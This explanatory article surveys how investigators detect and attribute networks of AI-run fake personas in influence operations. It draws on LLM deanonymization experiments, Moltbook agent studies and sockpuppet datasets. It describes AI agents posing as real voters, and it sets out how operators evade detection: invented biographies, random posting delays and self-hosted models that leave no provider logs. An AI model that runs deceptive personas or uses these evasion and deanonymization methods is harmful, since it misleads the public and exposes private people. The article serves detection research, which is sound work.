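# Using LLM account-linkage methods to detect and attribute AI-run persona networks

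## What it means to attribute a network of AI-run personas

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a biography and opinions, that an online account presents as a real person. In a persona network, one operator controls several personas that pose as unrelated people. Such networks existed before language models could write for them. Since 2017, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reported takedowns of more than 200 covert influence operations and other adversarial networks. Language models can now run the personas, and they can also link a real person's pseudonymous accounts using ordinary posts, which raises the question of whether the same methods work on invented personas.

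Take ten accounts on a social network in the weeks before a state election. One belongs, by its profile, to a nurse in Dayton, another to a retired machinist. They all argue about the same ballot measure and now and then they disagree. In fact a single agent system writes every post and decides when each account speaks, and a consulting firm pays for it. An investigator can ask four things about these accounts:

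- Does one party control them all?
- Is software running them?
- Which model wrote the text?
- Who is the operator, meaning the person, company or state that set up the network and decides what it is for?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, if ten real voters each asked a chatbot to tidy up their comments, a detector of machine-written text would correctly flag all ten comments, even though no network existed.

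Investigators can detect that accounts are under common control without knowing who controls them. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) studied nine comment communities on Disqus. It identified accounts that, on at least three occasions, posted from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other. This rule yielded 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups. It does not depend on who the people were, or on whether a person or a program typed the comments. Platforms enforce their rules on a similar basis. According to Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company based its takedowns on the behavior it saw, regardless of who the actors were or what they said.

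Investigators can also know nearly everything about a network except who operates it. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an influence-for-hire service that ran more than 100 personas with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It was clear that the personas were under common control, that they were automated and which model they used, but the people behind the service remained unknown. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, learned more about the operator in the case described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), but could not fully identify it. OpenAI knew that its model had written social media posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, and judged that the ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia. It could not determine how the users of those accounts were related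 to the institute, or to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the institute's website.

Investigators sometimes identify the operator before they find the network's accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert online operations. OpenAI then searched the open web and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in those reports. One of the operations had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed a similar case, in which a propaganda system that generates personas came to light through documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy rather than through the system's accounts.

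Investigators may not be able to tell who controls a single account even when they recognize the wider campaign. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that the research firm Graphika flagged a self-described Philippine culture blog with more than 200,000 followers that had begun to post pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or the original owner had sold or otherwise lost it.

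### Terms

A sockpuppet is an account whose controller also controls at least one other account and hides the link between them. Kumar and colleagues used a broader definition that doesn't require hiding the link, because some of the controllers they found gave their paired accounts similar display names and didn't try to pass as different people. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks, such as opening accounts and posting, with little human input.

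Linkage means deciding that the same person or operator controls two accounts. Deanonymization ties a pseudonymous account to a real, named person. For human users, linkage often leads to deanonymization, since one of the linked accounts may carry the real name. This doesn't work for personas, because the person described doesn't exist. If a persona claims to be a nurse in Dayton, a search for her may lead to someone whose name or face the operator borrowed. The International Burke Institute's website credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science and showed her photograph, so a tool that matched that profile to a real name would identify the professor rather than the operator.

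Attribution means naming the operator behind a network, with a stated degree of confidence. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, use the word only for a methodical process of collecting evidence, assessing it and approving it for publication, not for mere blame. (An influence operation is an organized, usually covert effort to shift public opinion or debate.) Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) borrows its confidence levels from US intelligence practice. High confidence means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, though it could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not of high enough quality or not corroborated well enough. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious doubts about the sources.

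Investigators may confidently attribute a network to a contractor without identifying the client. Pamment and Smith discuss the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St. Petersburg that the Russian government did not own, although it probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. A service that sells personas poses the same problem.

AI agents add another step to attribution. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, which operator deployed the agent. The method identifies the customer account behind the model calls, but the customer may not be the operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who used a stolen access key to an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack further organizations, so the customer on record was a victim.

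Coordinated inauthentic behavior is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has deleted that condition, though its security page still defines the term by that aim. Neither version of the policy mentions automation, so a network run entirely by people can qualify.

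### Four families of signal and who can see them

**What accounts say** includes their claims, the links they share and their micro-data, which are small personal facts scattered through their posts, such as a city, a job or a liked film. Micro-data helps link human accounts because it describes one real person's life, but an operator can give each AI persona a different set. Shared material is also weak evidence, since anyone can copy it. OpenAI found an account in one operation posting images that an earlier Chinese network had also used, but judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

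Stylometry identifies the author of a text from measurable habits, such as sentence length or pronoun use. Kumar and colleagues found that two sockpuppets run by the same person wrote more like each other than like ordinary users. Language models complicate this comparison because the habits may come from a model that many unrelated people use. Some traces of the operator still appear in the text. An article on the Burke Institute's site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation that left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated.

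**Account behavior over time** includes posting hours, replies, reposts and which accounts appear in the same threads. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that studying accounts one at a time can hide coordination that comparing them with other users would reveal. This kind of detection assumes that genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another, which an agent can exploit if it is instructed to vary each persona's habits.

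**Infrastructure signals** are technical traces such as IP addresses, devices, sign-up dates, payment details and web domains. They are the most direct evidence of control and of the operator's identity, so operators try to mask them. The Russian users in OpenAI's case connected through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from.

No single party sees all of this.

| Signal | Platform | AI provider | Outside researcher |
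|---|---|---|---|
| What accounts say | All posts on its own service, including closed groups | Prompts and drafts, whether or not anyone posts them, for its own models | Public posts on several platforms, until a takedown removes them |
| How they write | The text as posted | The model's original output, plus the operator's own wording in prompts | The text as posted |
| Behavior over time | Posting, private activity, attempts to get around security checks | Timing and batches of requests | Public timestamps, reposts, follows |
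| Infrastructure | Sign-up dates, email addresses, IP addresses | Customer accounts, connection data, session logs | Domain registrations, company records, occasional leaks |

Chocron and colleagues call the split between what the platform can see and what the model provider can see an observability gap. The platform can see the ten accounts argue about the ballot measure, but not whose model account produces the arguments. The provider has the requests and the customer account but cannot directly see where the text went. Neither can link the posts to the customer from its own records alone, although a provider can search public posts for its model's output, as OpenAI does.

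The provider may also have no records. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on its own machines leaves no logs with any vendor, and Chocron and colleagues place such agents outside the scope of their method. If a hosting company serves the downloadable model to customers, that company still has records. The Chinese law enforcement user's status reports referred to locally deployed models, so missing provider logs are already a practical problem.

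Outside researchers depend heavily on what platforms choose to tell them. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published investigations of influence operations, of which 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and another 10 added evidence to an outside attribution. Platforms seldom released the technical data behind their attributions, so researchers were often trying to corroborate a conclusion without the evidence that had produced it. Governments can also draw on intercepted communications and human sources, but they too tend to publish only their conclusions.

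### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision and recall measure how well a linkage method works. Precision is the share of claimed links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common true links are among all the cases examined.

Suppose the ten accounts are in a forum with 90 genuine voters. The 100 accounts form 4,950 possible pairs, of which 45 are true links, a base rate of 1 in 110. Suppose also that a tool finds 36 of the 45, a recall of 80 percent, and wrongly links 1 percent of the other 4,905 pairs, or about 49. Of the 85 links it reports, 36 are correct, a precision of 42 percent. If the forum has 990 genuine voters instead, there are 499,500 pairs, still with 45 true links, and the same 1 percent error rate produces about 4,995 false ones. Precision drops below 1 percent, although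 neither the tool nor the network has changed.

Real base rates can be low. Kumar and colleagues identified 3,656 sockpuppets among 2,897,847 users, or about 1 account in 800. That is probably an undercount, because they wanted high precision and set strict criteria, for instance by discarding the most heavily shared IP addresses. They acknowledged that looser criteria might yield more sockpuppets but also more false positives.

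### Degrees of automation

Whether software is running a network rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on risks in Africa, propose five properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- multiplicity: several agents or personas instead of one text generator;
- persistence: identities, memories or roles that last over time;
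- coordination: actions that serve a shared campaign objective;
- adaptation: changes in response to engagement, platform conditions or events;
- collective agency: the system's capacity to allocate tasks, share information and revise tactics with less human direction.

They also divide AI-enabled influence into four levels. At the lowest level, people use models to write or translate messages. At the second, people still largely direct coordinated personas with distinct identities. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets across accounts with less supervision. The highest level, which they treat as speculative, consists of swarms that revise their own intermediate goals.

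Actual cases differ in how much people hand over to AI. In a University of Zurich experiment on the discussion site Reddit, dozens of accounts posted AI-written comments, posing as people such as a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Researchers reviewed the comments before they were posted, Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case with more automation, in which people asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. AI agents did even more in campaigns from Iran, China and groups in Israel that the New York Times investigated in 2026, handling every stage from opening accounts to coordinating posts, according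 to US officials in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026).

Schroeder and colleagues nonetheless see no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two claims are compatible because agents can carry out every stage of a campaign whose aims people have set. Similarly, ten accounts that repost one central message on a schedule are coordinated and automated, but they don't adapt to anything.

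The degree of automation matters to an investigator because each task handed to software can remove a trace of the human operator. OpenAI judged one set of ChatGPT accounts likely Chinese in origin; their users wrote prompts in Chinese and were active mostly during mainland business hours. An agent posting for ten personas can post at any hour. The operator's working hours may then show up only in the record of instructions to the agent, which neither the platform hosting the personas nor an outside researcher can see.

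## Experiments that link human accounts with language models

Researchers usually test linkage on real people because some disclose which accounts are theirs, which gives researchers known matches to check results against. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest set of experiments, reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave language models ordinary posts and measured how often the models could connect a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account of the same person.

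### The Netflix Prize attack

Their method builds on a 2008 attack by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Each record listed films, ratings and dates. A film that appeared in both records counted toward a match if the ratings and dates roughly agreed, and an obscure film counted for more than a popular one. They named the profile with the highest match score only if that score passed a threshold, and otherwise made no guess.

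Lermen and colleagues rebuilt this attack as a baseline to compare language models against. In their version for professional profiles, each attribute, such as a city, an employer or a programming language, has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of users who have it. An attribute shared by 9 users therefore weighs four times as much as one shared by 9,999. The similarity of two profiles is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of all attributes that appear in either.

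The attack needs data in a table, so forum posts must first be converted. Language models can do this because they are good at extracting personal facts from free text. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online posts. In 2025, Du and colleagues presented AutoProfiler, a team of four AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. The researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to match those attributes to a real identity.

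### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process in four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. In an invented example, a LinkedIn profile describes a hydrologist in Tacoma who studied in Bergen and used to inspect dams. She also posts on a programming forum as "siltfan", and the task is to find that account among thousands.

In the extract stage, a language model reads each account's posts and summarizes what they reveal about the author. Siltfan has never stated her job, but over four years she has complained about rain gauges at work, mentioned a Norwegian degree and asked about ferry times on Puget Sound. The summary includes those details and omits her hundreds of posts about software bugs.

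The search stage turns every summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the hydrologist's profile form a shortlist. Siltfan might come twelfth on it, behind several other water engineers.

In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. The engineer ranked first once wrote that he had never lived abroad, so the model rejects him and chooses siltfan. The 2008 attack had no such step and could only return its top-scoring record.

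The calibrate stage determines whether to report the match. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.93. Someone who can tolerate one wrong link in ten might report everything above 0.80, which would include siltfan, but someone who can tolerate only one in a hundred might need a threshold of 0.95 and would miss her. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed precision, usually 90 or 99 percent.

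### Results on Hacker News, LinkedIn and Reddit

The simplest experiment used an AI agent with web search instead of the four stages. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's activity and removed names, usernames and personal websites, and the agent then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90 percent. Each profile cost $1 to $4. The summaries still included employers, universities and hobbies, and these users had never tried to hide, so the task was easier than most real cases.

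The agent did less well on Reddit. Of 25 people who posted in academic communities, it identified 13 and misidentified 5. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified 9 and misidentified 1. Many in the career group discussed software in general terms and mentioned few employers or projects, which left the agent little to search for.

The largest test of the four-stage method involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, the rebuilt Netflix attack found 0.1 percent of the matches, embedding search alone found 4.4 percent, and search followed by reasoning found 45.1 percent. The full method made about 445 correct links and four or five wrong ones. Most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist. Extra reasoning effort helped only at 99 percent precision, where it raised recall from 36.0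 to 45.1 percent. At 90 percent precision, low and high effort both found about 55 percent.

Matching accounts was much harder without biographical details. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the main community and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts. The method could use only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99 percent precision, it found 2.8 percent of the matches. Recall was 1.2 percent for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 17.0 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more, but only 241 users were in the latter group.

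The final experiment split Reddit users' histories in time, with a one-year gap so that the two halves wouldn't discuss the same news. The method had to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later halves among 10,000. Embedding search alone found 16.0 percent of the matches at 99 percent precision, and adding a model to choose from the 15 nearest candidates raised that to 20.3 percent. The biggest improvement came from calibrating with a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible, producing a ranking of all the matches. This raised recall to 38.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the classical baseline. The ranking needs a large batch of cases, so it would suit a platform checking thousands of accounts better than a journalist checking one.

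### How recall falls as the candidate pool grows

With more candidates, more people resemble the target by chance. The true match is then more likely to drop off the shortlist, and the method needs stronger evidence to keep its precision. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning the LinkedIn experiment on smaller samples of the Hacker News accounts. Recall at 90 percent precision was as follows.

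| Candidate accounts | Search and reasoning | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The full method's recall falls roughly along the line 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*), where *N* is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The figures for a million accounts and above assume that this trend continues, which nobody has tested. For the Reddit histories, a similar projection gives about 35 percent at a million candidates, but it is based on only three pool sizes.

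An investigator can keep the pool small by comparing only accounts that have something in common, for example having argued about the same ballot measure. That helps only if the pool contains the right match. Every target in these runs had a match in the pool. In a separate estimate for Reddit, recall at 90 percent precision fell to about 9 percent when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

### How far to trust the numbers

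Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high, because people who link their own accounts probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden, and because two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one do. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for ordinary accounts, since a cautious method should not guess wrongly more often about people who reveal less. That is plausible for human users, though they couldn't test it on people whose identities nobody knows.

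The models might also have seen the Reddit and Hacker News posts during training. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning effort improved the results, which memory alone wouldn't explain. The team warns of surveillance of dissidents and journalists, and it released neither its code nor its datasets, so other researchers can't rerun the exact attack.

### Later studies

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested AI agents on the Netflix data. They took a few ratings from each of 1,000 users, altered some of the scores and dates, and asked the agents to find the matching records. With eight films per user, the old attack succeeded 98 to 99 percent of the time and the agents did about the same. With only two films, GPT-5 found the right record for 79.2 percent of users, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 percent for the old attack. Claude 4.5 averaged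 53.3 percent, and its results varied widely between runs.

The classical attack works well on clean tables and a small pool. It failed in the LinkedIn experiment, with a baseline of 0.1 percent, largely because LinkedIn and Hacker News hold different, messier information about a person. Language models improve on it most when the evidence is sparse or has to be extracted from prose.

Success rates depend heavily on whom researchers try to identify, as shown by work on a set of interviews that Anthropic published with identifying details partly removed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, identified 6 of 24 scientists who had described specific research projects. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 9 of 33 who had talked about their past research, and got 2 wrong. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with office workers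 and creative professionals, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. These counts rest on the researchers' own judgment. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), which assesses matches in a similar way, acknowledges that the participants never confirmed them.

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people so that they could reliably check the models' answers. The five best of their 15 model setups identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of those five used models that anyone can download. The main difficulty was getting the right name to appear in the search results. When it did, the models identified the person 91.2 percent of the time. Three downloadable models identified 15 to 28 percent of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training.

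In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could use prompts to recognize a known customer whose requests arrive through an anonymizing service. They compared embeddings of new conversations with older ones and accepted a 10 percent false-alarm rate, meaning that one in ten unknown users would wrongly match someone on file. At that rate they recognized 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers in at least one conversation, but only about 10 percent of users in a much larger set of general chats. Tools that rewrite prompts to hide the author's style made little difference.

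In their early trials, unlike in the LinkedIn experiment, asking a language model to reorder the candidate matches did not improve on the simpler methods. The median conversation in the two datasets has only 45 to 58 words of user text, so there may be little for a model to reason about. The benefit of the reason stage probably depends on having long, informative profiles to compare.

### Why invented biographies remove the main signal

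All these methods rely on the facts of a real person's life staying the same across accounts. The hydrologist can change her username, but she still has the same degree, job and ferry route, and the extract stage collects facts of that kind. Lermen and colleagues contrast their method, which mainly uses what people say, with stylometry, which tries to set aside what a text is about.

The method would miss the link between personas if their operator gave each one a different life, even if every stage worked as designed. The extract stage would correctly describe one account as a nurse in Dayton and another as a retired machinist. The search stage would then place them far apart, and if a model did compare them, the differences would be good evidence that they were different people.

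It could also produce a false link. A real nurse in Dayton who posts about local politics may match the invented nurse on city, job and opinions better than any of the operator's other accounts do.

To measure the effect of false details, Wen and Li took 143 artificial interviews that at least one model had solved and replaced true facts with plausible false ones of the same kind, such as a different city or employer. Changing less than 1 percent of the characters cut average accuracy from 75.1 to 34.2 percent and left 44 interviews unsolved by any model. When models did succeed, they often relied on true details that the edits had missed, or dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. An invented persona has no true biography that a model could recover in these ways.

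The method might still work when one persona has several accounts. If the nurse from Dayton appears on Reddit and Facebook with the same job, children and favorite films, both accounts describe one consistent, though fictional, person. The same would be true if the operator brought her back under a new username after a ban. Linking the nurse to the machinist is harder, and linking human accounts does little to prepare researchers for it.

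The human experiments also left out the accounts that would have been most informative for detecting AI-run personas. For the time-split dataset, Lermen and colleagues removed a list of known bots, users who averaged more than 24 comments a day, and users whose names ended in "bot" or "gpt". They also required at least three years of activity. These filters made sense for a study of people, but the results don't show how the method handles AI agents. Pham and colleagues deleted conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters, because most came from automated programs. An operator who reuses one set of instructions across several customer accounts could produce that pattern.

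### Traces an operator might still leave

An operator can invent biographies freely, but the accounts still have to serve one purpose and often run on the same software. The most useful evidence would be traces that the operator can't easily vary between personas. Much of what researchers know about such traces comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents don't pose as people, so researchers can use it to study how agents behave but not how well a hidden network would evade detection.

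**Shared instructions.** According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people set up Moltbook agents with text files that specify their beliefs, personality and posting rules. An operator might write one such file and change only the biography for each persona. The shared text could then be detectable in the accounts' behavior, especially when the operator changes that text. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues identified six changes to the instruction files that Moltbook itself distributes to agents. Firm rules, such as limits on how often to post, changed behavior immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents carry out.

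Ten personas that all change their habits on the same afternoon might share an instruction file, but they don't necessarily share an owner. The Moltbook agents belonged to many unrelated owners and changed together because they all followed the platform's file. A popular template for running social media agents could also make unrelated personas on other platforms look like one network.

Investigators might try to recover the instructions from the posts. *PTP* (2026) describes a technique for reconstructing a prompt from a single response, whereas an earlier technique needed about 64 responses. If it worked on social media posts, investigators could check whether different personas' prompts share the same wording. This would be difficult because an agent's prompt may contain a biography, a memory of past conversations and the thread it is replying to, while the post may be only two sentences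 long.

AI companies already have the prompts, so they don't need to reconstruct them. The methods that Pham and colleagues tested could help a company notice that several customer accounts belong to one operator, even if the personas sound nothing alike. Their better results came from programmers with an average of 27 conversations each, and an operator who manages a network every day might leave at least as much material. The methods would fail if the operator had another AI model write the instructions or ran the model on private machines. Chocron and colleagues instead plant distinctive text where an agent will read it and have the AI company search its logs for that text.

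**Shared targets.** The nurse and the machinist can have different families and tastes in films, but both have to argue about the ballot measure because that is what the consulting firm is paying for. An extract stage built for persona networks could record which issues, people and links an account keeps returning to, and ignore its biography. But real campaigners also share targets. Ten members of a nurses' union might push the same measure, with the same links, in the same week. A common target is a good way to choose which accounts to compare, but it can't establish that one party controls them.

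**Timing.** Many agents act on a schedule. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes agents that wake every four hours or more, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give a default interval of 30 minutes. *The Moltbook Illusion* measures regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and treats values below 0.5 as a sign of automation. An account whose gaps average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, would score 0.25.

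Irregular posting doesn't show that a person is in charge. As *Autoreflection* (2026) points out, an agent may post when someone mentions it, wait because it has hit a usage limit, or stop because its owner has closed the laptop. An operator can also add random delays.

Regular timing is also weak evidence of who controls an account. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 115,232 Moltbook agents, about two thirds of those it examined, as coordinated inauthentic accounts because they showed at least one of four warning signs. Of these, 98,504 posted in rapid bursts and 80,960 posted near-duplicate text, with some overlap. Only 27 belonged to groups that posted in the same thread within seconds of one another, which is the most direct sign of coordination between accounts. A manual check of 200 flagged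 accounts upheld 94 percent, but bursts and repetition are expected on a site built for software, so most of the two-thirds figure is better evidence of automation than of common control.

**Style and traces of the owner.** Personas written by the same model may resemble each other more than their biographies suggest. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models and found that none produced personas as varied as real people, and that generating more of them didn't help. In free text, the models kept visible traits such as gender and country but lost age and social class. Agents may also drift out of character. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and even more weakly the more they interacted. A persona presented as a retired machinist would arouse suspicion if it gradually stopped sounding like one,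 but the style that emerged might be only the model's default rather than the owner's.

An agent's behavior may partly reflect its owner's. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on Twitter. They measured 43 features, including topics, values, mood and style, and found a statistically significant relationship for 37. The relationships were weak, with a median correlation of 0.067 across all 43 features. They cite earlier work that put the consistency of one person's style across two platforms at about 0.10 to 0.15. Correlations this small can be detectable across thousands of pairs but still be of little use for identifying one agent's owner.

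Luo and colleagues also found that 34.6 percent of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners, such as a job or a health problem. One such disclosure could help an investigator more than all 43 correlations, because it is a fact about a real person that the human linkage methods could use. These agents were personal assistants, though, and many had learned about their owners through everyday work. A careful operator would run personas on a separate system with no personal information on it.

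**Recycled details.** An operator who asks a model to invent ten lives may get the same details several times. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from very short prompts. Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Invented biographies can also repeat details. The life stories generated for *Synonymix* (2026) contained different facts, but several mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor".

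Hamilton and Mimno found nearly all the recurring terms in the output of all four models, each from a different developer. Two accounts that both recall a childhood kitchen floor under a fluorescent lamp may therefore look connected when they aren't. Details like these suggest that a model wrote the text, but they don't distinguish one operator from another.

Repeated names are also easy to remove. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a method that cuts name repetition by 95 percent without retraining the model, although plots still converged when the prompt gave the model nothing to work from. A detail that the operator supplied would be stronger evidence, such as a misspelled street name or a wrong date that appears in several personas' stories but nowhere else.

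### Whether agents could be easier to link than people

Agents might give investigators more text to compare than people do, because they can post every day for months. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) recorded 6,384 posts in 15 days from Moltbook's most active author, or about 425 a day, although it did not verify that every account was an AI. More shared detail made accounts easier to link in the film experiment, where recall at 99 percent precision was about 14 times higher for users with ten or more films in common than for users with one. If agents repeat themselves reliably, a long record could reveal habits that would stay hidden in a few dozen human comments.

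However, more text helps only if it contains more of the right evidence. Ten thousand posts by the invented nurse would give a detailed picture of the nurse, and perhaps of the model that wrote her, but might reveal nothing about the consulting firm. The operator also controls how often a persona posts. A persona meant to pass as a voter in Dayton has no reason to post 425 times a day, and an agent can easily post only twice a week.

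The search, reason and calibrate stages could work on other evidence with little change, but the extract stage would need to look for signs of the operator instead of facts about the author, and the confidence thresholds would have to be set again. Lermen and colleagues' argument that wrong guesses stay rare outside their test data assumes that unrelated people seldom share several unusual details, but unrelated personas written by the same model may often do so. Thresholds also may not carry over from one model to another. In Wen and Li's tests, 97 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's very-high-confidence answers were right, but only 44 percent of its high-confidence answers were, while the gap for six other setups was between 7 and 22 points. To set thresholds for personas, investigators would need networks whose members they already know, and other AI-written accounts to measure how often the method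 links unrelated ones.

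## Studies of sockpuppet networks whose operators were known

Researchers have several large collections of accounts that they know, or have good reason to believe, were run by the same operator. The evidence linking the accounts comes from connection records, Wikipedia's investigations of its own editors, or platforms' lists of accounts they have removed. Most of these networks predate AI agents. Researchers could study only networks that had been caught, so the collections leave out the operators who hid best.

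### Where the labels come from

Kumar and colleagues identified sockpuppets on Disqus with a rule adapted from the practice of Wikipedia's administrators. The rule needs private connection data, which Disqus supplied. To avoid chance matches, they dropped the 5 percent of accounts that used the most IP addresses. This made the labels more reliable but would also have removed an operator who kept switching connections. The rule also misses anyone who uses an account once and abandons it.

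Any Wikipedia user can report a suspected sockpuppet but must supply evidence. An administrator then decides the case, sometimes with help from a "checkuser", one of a few dozen trusted editors who can see IP addresses. Mielinytė (2023), in *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, notes that no single sign is conclusive, so administrators also rely on judgment and intuition. The labels taken from these cases therefore vary in quality. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) reused an earlier set of 623 Wikipedia cases but kept only the 305 that administrators had confirmed.

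Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, assembled the largest Wikipedia collection, which covers 23,610 investigations. It includes only sockpuppets that somebody had reported. Wikipedia doesn't archive false accusations together, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often accusations are wrong.

Only the takedown data include the operator's identity. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 campaigns that a social media platform removed and attributed to 16 state actors. It also includes about 303,000 control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days. Some of these controls are organized spammers mislabeled as ordinary users, because popular hashtags such as #crypto attract them too. The dataset contains the campaign accounts' full histories, sometimes spanning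 years, but at most 100 posts from particular days for each control account. A detector could learn this difference instead of signs of coordination.

Takedowns may also miss much of an operation. In June 2020 Twitter published data on 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's ruling party. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compares them with 7,973 suspected accounts that researchers had found live on the site.

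### How sockpuppets behaved in nine comment communities

Sockpuppets on Disqus averaged 699 posts, compared with 19 for other users. Kumar and colleagues therefore matched each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who had posted about as often and in the same discussions. They compared pairs of accounts under common control with random pairs of ordinary users.

| Measure | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
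|---|---|---|
| Posts that are replies | 65% | 51% |
| Words per sentence | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |
| How often an account's contacts also talk to each other (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Comment threads in which both accounts of a pair posted | 6.57 | 0.33 |
| Votes by a pair on each other's posts | 9.35 | 0.40 |

A single sockpuppet looked much like any other account. It replied more, started fewer discussions, used "I" and "you" slightly more often, and was more central in the reply network. Large differences appeared only when the two accounts in a pair were considered together.

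Kumar and colleagues measured their predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.68 at deciding whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and 0.91 at telling a known sockpuppet's partner from a matched ordinary user. On the second task, activity alone scored 0.86, writing alone 0.80, and votes, reports and deletions only 0.56.

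The activity score is probably inflated, because two accounts counted as a pair only if they had repeatedly posted in the same discussion within minutes of each other, and one of the activity features was the number of threads they shared. The writing score is less affected because the labeling rule did not use the text.

One account in a pair supported the other in about 30 percent of cases and argued against it in about 10 percent, sometimes with points so weak that they may have been meant to discredit the opposing side. An investigator who looks only for agreement would miss pairs that stage arguments. Operators were also more careful with what the public could see. Display names within a pair were 25 percent more similar than chance would predict, while email addresses, which only administrators could see, were 50 percent more similar.

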